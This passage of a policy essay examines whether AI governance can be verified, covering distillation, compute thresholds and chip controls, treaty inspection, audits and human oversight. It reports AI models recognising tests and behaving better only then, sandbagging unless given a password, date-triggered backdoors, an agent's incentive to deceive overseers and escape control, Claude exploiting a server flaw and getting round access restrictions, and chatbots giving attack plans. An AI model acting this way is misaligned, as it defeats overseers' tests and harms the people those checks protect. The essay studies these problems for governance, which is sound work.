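Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI describes an early demonstration in which researchers made a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT that kept 97% of its abilities and took 3% of the compute. Ansari reports that distillation creates a loophole, because a company could train a "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and sell a "student" trained below it. A regulator could close the loophole by applying duties to internal deployment, as California partly does, but only if the company admits the teacher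 exists.

Distillation of somebody else's model is the harder case. In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said the Chinese firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, probably with their government's awareness. The advisory calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. It also lists which models each firm targeted and how the firm disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

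If the agencies are right, a company can partly replace the chips it cannot buy with answers from models that other people trained. But "billions of tokens" is little compared with ordinary training data. Caputo puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens, so even 100 billion distilled tokens would add less than 1%. Those tokens are far more useful than random web pages because they can contain worked solutions to hard problems. Still, a firm that collected them would most likely use them to improve a model it had already trained at great expense. Distillation therefore seems to help companies reach known capabilities sooner and to weaken chip controls, without making large training runs unnecessary.

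Distillation also shifts detection to the company whose model is being copied, because the evidence is in its customer records and counting chips doesn't reveal it. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three of the Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic evidently didn't notice the copying until it was already extensive. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time as American companies get better at detecting and blocking distillation.

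Finally, a developer can spread one training run over many sites, so each cloud company could see only a modest job and report nothing. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Its developers could in theory have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. The machines still have to exchange results, but new methods need much less communication. In one project, INTELLECT-1, they synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters this way, across continents and at ordinary internet speeds. These models are far smaller than frontier ones, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with the frontier.

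### Export controls and smuggled chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover chipmaking machines. The controls work only if someone verifies who ends up with the hardware, notices when a buyer in a third country resells it, and stops restricted firms from renting the same chips over the internet. Ansari points out that the controls don't provide the means to do any of this.

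Assessments differ on how well the chip controls have worked. One that Ansari cites calls them "mostly successful", with relatively little diversion, while another describes Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. The answer also depends on what the controls are for. A little diversion hardly matters if the aim is to slow a rival's whole industry. But if the aim is to prevent any secret training run above some size, then, as Barnett points out, success depends on the absolute number of untracked chips, however small their share of the world's total. Smuggled chips are a particular problem because they leave few formal records.

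Chips could help report their own location. A trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, and several servers can narrow down its position. An owner can add delay to make a chip look further away but cannot make it look closer. Ansari reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Smuggling is an ordinary enforcement problem that more funding and more customs officers can reduce.

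### How a treaty would work

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues shows what full verification might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Inspectors would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. This would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing AI.

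To enforce this, the coalition would first locate the world's AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Owners would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site. Chip factories would have to account for everything they produced. Inspectors at the sites would check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. States that broke the rules would first face sanctions and could eventually have their projects disrupted.

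The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the current state of the art. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. A violator could link 100 such clusters and finish in two weeks if communication between them caused no slowdown. The coalition would therefore also have to look for coordinated networks of small sites.

Falling compute requirements threaten this arrangement more than cheating does. Scher and colleagues say that if algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would shrink threefold a year, from 16 chips to about five after one year and less than one after three. At Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year, it would be below two chips after the first year. Inspectors would soon have to monitor people's home computers, which the drafters think may be impossible and would be wrong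 even if it were possible.

The treaty therefore restricts research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that if governments control only compute, progress will continue through data and algorithms. Verifying a research ban may be easier than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Barnett adds that a government would struggle to recruit leading researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing.

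Here AI capability does threaten the treaty directly. An inspector can ask a scientist what she has been working on, and can notice when she disappears from public life. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs far fewer scientists. The inspector would instead have to establish what the AI in a data centre was computing, and whether a task that looked like harmless engineering was really improving training methods. To do that, the inspector would have to understand the AI's work, which the regime was supposed to make unnecessary.

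### Which verification tools exist

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by function and by readiness. The table gives a selection.

| Mechanism | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
| Workload classification | Software infers from power and network use whether a cluster is training AI | Usable now with cooperative owners |
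| Location checks | Servers time a chip's replies to work out where it is | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | A circuit counts operations and can halt the chip at a set limit | Needs research and development |
| Proof of training | A developer saves snapshots during training, and inspectors re-run samples to see if they match | Needs research and development |
| Multiparty control | Chips begin a large run only after several parties have approved it cryptographically | Speculative |

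The tools that would give rivals the most assurance are mostly the least developed. Workload classifiers, for example, have reached 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested them against an owner who disguises the work. On-chip metering would be harder to fool. The H100 already has operation counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's firmware.

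Chips may not need perfect security. A state with good laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands of chips would take an enormous amount of work. Ansari proposes that designers aim to make tampering leave traces, so that an inspector who opens a sample of chips would probably detect it.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari uses estimates of 18 months to four years for developing on-chip mechanisms and another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough. If work started at the end of 2026, the mechanisms would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such designs only while a few manufacturers dominate the market, and Ansari thinks that dominance could end by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one.

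A pause could become unstable sooner than that. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between a country that leads in AI and a follower. As both accumulate computing power during the pause, a country that cheats would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement holds for 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. The exact durations depend on Gan's assumptions, but the direction is plausible and suggests that governments should have monitoring ready before they agree to a pause.

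### Counting centrifuges and judging models

Advocates of an AI treaty often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors count centrifuges, measure the isotopes in uranium and look for traces of undeclared material. They don't have to be better at enriching uranium than the engineers whose work they check. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that AI capabilities cannot be verified in this way, because the inspector has to be about as capable as the system being inspected.

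This is too strong as a general rule. An inspector can give a model a problem that is hard to solve but easy to check, and a correct answer proves that the model has the ability. A wrong answer proves much less, since the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time, or might have failed on purpose. A treaty that forbids a capability depends on proving that the capability is absent, and the inspector's own skill may well matter for that.

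Compute verification was attractive because inspectors can count chips, much as nuclear inspectors count centrifuges, without having to judge how capable a model is. But the count is useful only while the relation between chips and capability is stable. Physics fixes how much uranium of a given purity a bomb of a given design needs, but the number of operations needed to train a model that can design a pathogen is not fixed and has been falling severalfold each year. Once it falls low enough, inspectors will have to examine the models themselves.

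Fissile material is radioactive, so detectors at a border can pick it up, while a crate of chips looks like any other electronics. Nobody can copy uranium the way they can copy a model's weights. Even with good instruments, the nuclear regime has had serious failures. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations. Those failures were political, because inspectors could report accurately on a country's centrifuges but couldn't make its government give them up.

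### Why frontier training still needs vast sites

Defenders of compute governance can reply that the most capable models depend more than ever on huge computing sites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of this pays for serving customers, but a company would be unlikely to spend so much if better algorithms could replace the chips. Barnett, who is pessimistic about the long run, agrees that the great majority of AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres.

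The reply is right about where new capabilities first appear. The largest developers also benefit from efficiency gains, which they generally use to build better models rather than to save money. A list of the biggest data centres is therefore a good starting point for overseers who want to know who is likely to produce the next major advance, and no capability gap currently prevents them from compiling one.

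Once one developer has reached a level of capability, a compute threshold is a much weaker guide to who else can reach it. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model whose training took 10^27 operations. If the compute needed to reproduce it falls tenfold each year, another developer could do so below California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after two. If it falls threefold each year, this would take about two and four years. Governments would have only that time to prepare defences or decide on stricter controls.

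The delay also disappears if the original model leaks. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

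## Audits and dangerous-capability tests

When the number of chips behind a model no longer indicates what it can do, overseers have to examine the model itself. Auditors of a frontier model may read documents, interview engineers and inspect security, but most of the evidence about danger comes from tests. Capability tests show whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a protected network, and propensity tests show whether it would do something harmful given the chance, such as deceiving its user.

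The argument that audits keep people safe assumes, roughly, that the auditor gets enough access to the model and to the staff who know it. It also assumes that the tests draw out the model's full ability, that the model behaves during the tests as it will in use, and that the auditor can interpret the results. Finally, it assumes that if the results are bad, the company has to fix the model or keep it off the market. Whether the first and last assumptions hold depends mostly on the law and on the company's goodwill. Rising capability mostly threatens the assumptions about testing and interpretation.

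### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an auditor puts a model in 10,000 situations where it could misbehave, and it never does. If the model's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 10,000, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

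A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still allow 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. The company can apologise for a rude answer and retrain the model, but even one answer that helps someone make a nerve agent is too many. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the auditor would need about 300 million tests without a failure.

If the model recognises 80% of the tests and behaves well in those because it is being tested, only the other 2,000 provide information about how it behaves in use, and the bound rises to 15 in 10,000. Repetition has a similar effect. If the auditor wrote 100 scenarios and rephrased each one 100 times, and the model reacts the same way to every phrasing, the 10,000 tests provide only as much information as 100.

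| Clean tests that count | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 2,000 | 15 in 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |

The figure for 2,000 tests holds only if the tests that the model failed to recognise resemble real use, and they probably don't. Routine requests are easy to disguise because the auditor can copy genuine ones. The situations that matter most are rare in real life and tend to look staged, as when an agent reads that its company will replace it tomorrow and then happens to find an administrator's password. A model might therefore recognise nearly all the tests of dangerous situations and hardly any of the routine ones. The auditor doesn't know the 80% figure either. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought (the step-by-step reasoning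 text they produce before answering) that they seem to be in a test, but they can also recognise a test without writing that they have.

Sampling also misses failures that depend on a rare trigger. A model that misbehaves on one request in a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) gives the example of an agent that acts harmlessly until a set date, after its developer has released it. Running more tests before that date wouldn't reveal the harmful behavior.

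### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation gaming is when a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of building similar behaviour into its diesel cars, with software that detected an official emissions test and switched on the full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, since its training data contain many descriptions of AI tests.

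The International AI Safety Report 2026 concludes that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document describing how the company tested the model, includes an example from an outside audit. Apollo Research tested early versions before the model's release in February 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model frequently remarked that it was probably in a test. Apollo therefore did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

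A test result can still be valid when a model recognises the test, provided the model would have behaved the same way anyway. To check whether this was true of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test. According to the model's 2025 system card, it then misbehaved somewhat more often in some versions of the experiment. So at least part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on recognising the test.

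In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its strongest models have severe misalignment (aims or habits their developer did not intend) that appears in most situations and has gone unnoticed. It bases this judgement on the results of its alignment tests, together with its experience of earlier models and of training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an analysis of how it trained these models. The limitations it lists include that its models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes.

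These four arguments are less independent than they look. If earlier models had also hidden misalignment successfully, Anthropic's experience with them would look just as reassuring. The same problem affects a claim about one of those models, Mythos Preview. According to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Anthropic argued in April 2026 that its assessment would probably have detected the model if it had been coherently misaligned. An outsider can check such a claim by building models with a known flaw and seeing whether testers find it. Anthropic included exercises of this kind in its April assessment, and the British government's AI Security Institute has published a detailed experiment of its own.

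### The auditing games

Sandbagging means that a model conceals its real ability, for example by giving wrong answers in a test of hacking skill. On 9 December 2025, Britain's AISI announced the results of an experiment that tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which was a contest between two teams of three or four people.

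The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag, starting from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. These two scored at least 10 percentage points lower on one or more tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let a referee confirm that they still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team could give them odd habits that didn't affect their accuracy, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

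In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a network's internal activity. The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest models as sandbagging. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 worked examples. It classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

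The sandbaggers were hard to spot because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made their mistakes look natural. The honest models also had odd habits that looked suspicious. The probes worked better than reading transcripts and correctly indicated deception by one sandbagger on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them.

Training worked much better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. After training on a single correct demonstration of the test task, every sandbagger performed at full strength. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is dangerous doesn't need to settle that question, because they can train a copy, test it again and use the higher score.

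This method has two requirements that many audits won't meet. The auditor needs permission to train the model, which ordinary customers of a closed model do not have for this purpose. The auditor also needs correct demonstrations of the task being tested, since Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of other tasks did not work. The blue team took its demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. Human experts could supply them for a system less capable than themselves, but there may be nobody who can do so for the world's most capable model in a domain where it has surpassed the experts.

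The contest was hard for the blue team in one respect, because the red team built in the sandbagging deliberately, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to sandbag by accident might reveal this in its chain of thought, but its sandbagging might also be harder to remove than sandbagging tied to a simple password. The results are too limited to calculate a detection rate, since they cover one blue team and ten models, including those from an easier practice game. But they do show that a competent team with weeks of working time can fail to detect sandbagging in a model far weaker than those on the market in late 2026.

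### Tests that have become too easy

Tests can also understate a model's capability even when it performs as well as it can. Once a model solves every task in a test, a far stronger model gets the same score. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August assessment covered an unreleased system called Model 2. The company wrote that it was less confident than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

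The usual remedy is to write harder tests, which takes experts and money. This works as long as examiners can set problems whose answers they can check. Checking is fairly easy in hacking, where the model either gets into the computer or doesn't. It is much harder in long-term planning or research, where examiners may need years to find out whether a proposal was good. In those domains, the number of people able to write the tests can fall from few to none.

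Whether an inconclusive test delays a model's release depends on where the burden of proof lies. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A company that releases a model unless a test proves it dangerous would have gone ahead on the same evidence.

A bad result is usually much easier to interpret than a good one. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes an investigation by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government's work for Congress. Its investigators pretended to be planning attacks, and four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, gave them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid, in less than 12 hours in each case. The investigators needed no special access and presumably no more skill than a determined criminal has. Their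 results are enough to show, without any statistics, that the safeguards can fail.

With better access, auditors can also examine a company's reasoning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It gave non-public material to METR, whose *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. This finding does not mean that the risk was high. METR's reviewers did not need to be better at research than the model to reach it, because they were judging an argument that people had written down.

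Anthropic has also warned investors about the limits of its tests. In the prospectus for its stock offering, which became public on 26 October 2026, it says its models have got better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. It adds that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Kornbluh quotes a stronger warning from the same filing, that Anthropic "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify".

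Such warnings are weak evidence by themselves. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus because investors can sue over an omission but can hardly sue over too much caution. Anthropic's list ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, 2026). But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it downplays the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). The warning about verification probably deserves some weight because it agrees with the limitations that Anthropic's researchers listed in August.

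### Whether a capable planner can be tested at all

These difficulties might yield to better tests. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, make a stronger claim about one class of systems, which they call long-term planning agents. These agents choose their actions by working out what will best serve a goal over a long period. The article appeared in the journal Science, and its other authors are the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. Their argument can be laid out in five steps:

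1. An agent that pursues a long-term goal, such as collecting as much reward as possible, does worse if humans can withhold the reward or stop it.
2. It therefore has an incentive to deceive humans and escape their control if it gets the opportunity.
3. A test either gives the agent a real opportunity to escape control or only appears to.
4. If the opportunity is real and the agent is capable enough to use it, the test itself is dangerous.
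5. If the opportunity is fake, a sufficiently capable agent can tell, and behaving well is then its best plan. A safe agent and a dangerous one would get the same result.

If all five steps hold, no test of such an agent can be both safe and informative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

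The incentive in the first two steps is strongest for a system whose training rewards it for results in the world over a long period. It is weaker for a chatbot that finishes a reply and stops. Agents that work on a software project for days fall in between. Developers train them partly on whether they complete the task, but it is unclear whether this gives them any goal that lasts beyond the task. So the argument may not apply to the models on sale today, although companies have strong commercial reasons to build better long-term planners.

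Step five requires the agent to tell real escape opportunities from fake ones, and testers can make this difficult by replaying records of genuine work. An agent that is unsure which are real might also behave well outside the tests. Suppose it gains G by escaping control if the opportunity is real, loses L if it is a trap, and thinks the chance of a trap is q. It will try to escape only if (1 − q)G is greater than qL. If L is 99 times G, it holds back unless it is more than 99% sure that the opportunity is real. Frequent and realistic traps could therefore deter a dangerous agent for some time.

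Deterrence of this kind would keep people safe, but the auditor would learn nothing from it, because a deterred agent looks the same as a harmless one. It would also weaken as the agent got better at spotting traps. An agent that expected its company to replace it next week would have little to lose by misbehaving.

The choice in step three has intermediate options, because opportunities to misbehave vary in size. A tester could give an agent real access to an account holding $500. If the agent steals the money, the tester has learned something at a modest cost. Cohen and colleagues could reply that a patient agent would leave the $500 alone and wait for something worth the risk. That reply is reasonable for an ideal planner, but current models often misbehave in small and pointless ways, which small tests can catch.

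Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic discovered this behaviour because the model had access to the real internet, which also exposed some outsiders to it. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. Better isolation would prevent most such accidents, but it would also make the tests easier for the model to recognise. This trade-off is tolerable at present because the model's mistakes do little harm, but it gets worse as the harm a model could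 do during a test increases.

The best objection is that an auditor can examine more than behaviour. Probes read a network's internal activity, and retraining can bring out abilities that a model conceals. In the auditing games, both gave information that conversation with the model did not. If such methods become reliable, step five fails, because they could expose an agent even if it behaves perfectly. They aren't reliable yet. The red team fooled the probes with double negatives, and retraining can reveal an ability but not what an agent would do with it.

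Cohen and colleagues have shown that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a sufficiently capable planner is safe if it has a long-term goal and can recognise traps. This also complicates the prohibition they propose, because if tests cannot show which agents are too dangerous, regulators can't use them to decide which agents to prohibit. Regulators would have to go by the resources used to build an agent, which brings back the problem of falling compute requirements.

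### Disclosure and audit duties in force

The law does not yet require much of auditors. California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure statute. According to the text in AGORA, the largest developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They don't have to use outside evaluators, and can comply by stating that none took part.

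Some of SB 53's provisions address the right problems. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. But a developer can report only the deception it notices, so the reporting duty works best for models that deceive clumsily and would fail for one that deceived its developer successfully.

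The penalties are small for the firms concerned. A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is roughly what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law sets this maximum, and the legislature could raise it tenfold or more.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

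The accord initially had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company can meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

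According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord also leaves open who may act as an auditor, what independence requires and how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. The same firm could help design a company's safety controls, agree to examine only a few of them, and then report on them favourably. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. An audit on these terms could be worthless even if the model were easy to understand.

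Two proposals would make audits more independent by stopping companies from choosing the most lenient auditor. Kornbluh describes a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs that would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. An expert report for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommends that state-licensed auditors continuously oversee the largest laboratories. Both proposals would need funding. The federal government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs.

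### The dismissals at OpenAI

An audit also depends on what a company's employees feel free to tell the auditor. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

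Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either one is a problem for auditors. If OpenAI is right, experienced safety staff misjudged what they could share with an evaluator, and less experienced colleagues will probably now share less. If the researchers are right, the company punished them for cooperating with the people who check its work. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Colleagues who notice a model behaving oddly during a test may now hesitate to tell METR.

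None of this depends on how capable OpenAI's models are, and the same thing could happen at a company that makes brakes. SB 53 partly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting well-founded concerns about catastrophic danger or violations of the statute to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, but the legislature could add such evaluators as recipients with a short amendment.

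## Human oversight and the need to understand

An audit takes weeks, but a bank or a hospital may use the audited model for years. During those years the law relies largely on human oversight, which protects the public only if the overseer has enough time and authority, pays attention, and can tell a good output from a bad one. Employers can provide the time and authority, but whether the overseer can judge the outputs depends on how far the system's ability exceeds her own.

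### Four kinds of understanding

Understanding has an exact meaning only in relation to a decision. An overseer understands a system well enough for a decision if the evidence she can get lets her accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones, with few enough mistakes of either kind. A librarian reviewing book recommendations can tolerate far more mistakes than an engineer approving settings for a power plant.

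In everyday speech, "understanding a system" covers four abilities that don't always go together. Chess programs, which have outplayed the best humans for about two decades, are a good example:

- **Seeing an output.** Anyone at the board can see that the program has moved its rook.
- **Following the reasoning.** Even a grandmaster may be unable to explain why the rook went there.
- **Predicting behaviour.** A spectator who could predict every move would play as well as the program does. But she can confidently predict that the program will beat her.
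- **Verifying a result.** A beginner who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate without having understood any of the moves that led to it.

Checkmate is easy to verify because the rules of chess define it exactly. Nobody has written such rules for a fair hiring decision, so an overseer has to understand the reasons for the decision or rely on the system's past record. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. An overseer can often see what a system is doing, but has to use judgement to tell whether it is functioning as intended.

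### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known duty of this kind. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The organisation that uses the system must then appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, and the items need different kinds of understanding:

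| What the overseer must be able to do | What this mostly takes |
|---|---|
| Know the system's capacities and limits, and notice anomalies | Predicting its behaviour |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Knowing her own habits |
| Interpret the output correctly | Following the output, and often the reasoning |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Following the reasoning or verifying the result |
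| Interrupt the system, for example with a stop button | Seeing what it does |

An operator who sees an agent deleting the wrong files can press a stop button without knowing why the agent started. Overriding a recommendation is much harder, because she needs some reason to think it is wrong. Overriding a good system at random would make its decisions worse.

The Act does not specify how much understanding is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concludes that it remains hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough, and that compliance tests will be complex.

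*Article 14* requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, such as facial recognition, before anyone acts on it. It makes an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of false matches, only 4% get past both. But a strong resemblance is likely to fool both reviewers, so the real figure is probably somewhere between 4% and 20%. Where the system outperforms every available reviewer, the second will tend to miss the same errors as the first.

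Article 14 is among the duties postponed from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, these duties will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and from August 2028 to systems built into products such as medical devices. Gardhouse and colleagues add that AI agents do not necessarily count as high-risk, so a company could run some of them without any duty under Article 14. Legislators could amend the Act to remove the delay and cover these agents.

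### How people check a machine's advice

Experiments suggest that people often accept bad advice from a machine even when they have the evidence to reject it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25%, and even the very experienced only 46%.

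Training people to use AI critically may not solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The trial was small, and written cases are simpler than patients, but the doctors knew the advice could be wrong and were free to consult other sources.

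Reed and colleagues warn that human reviewers may eventually rubber-stamp whatever an AI suggests. In one experiment they cite (Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck, 2024), people followed advice labelled as coming from an AI even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment.

A more accurate system can weaken human oversight, because reviewers who rarely see an error stop looking for one. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 2 errors per 100 cases get through. A better system is wrong in 1% of cases, but its reviewer has grown used to good advice and catches only 20% of the errors, so 0.8 errors per 100 cases get through. The public is better off, but the reviewer now prevents one error in every 500 cases, down from one in about 12. That may be acceptable if the remaining errors do no more damage than the old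 ones did, but the lower error rate is little reassurance if they include a rare disaster or sabotage by the system.

Part of this decline comes from inattention, which employers can reduce. Airports insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff examine, which keeps them alert and shows who is missing things. A bank could plant faulty loan decisions in the same way. But someone has to know that a planted decision is faulty, and this gets harder once the system is better than everyone at the bank. In all these experiments the researchers knew the right answer, so the results apply most directly to AI at stage one, where experts can still check its work.

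### Cognitive comparability

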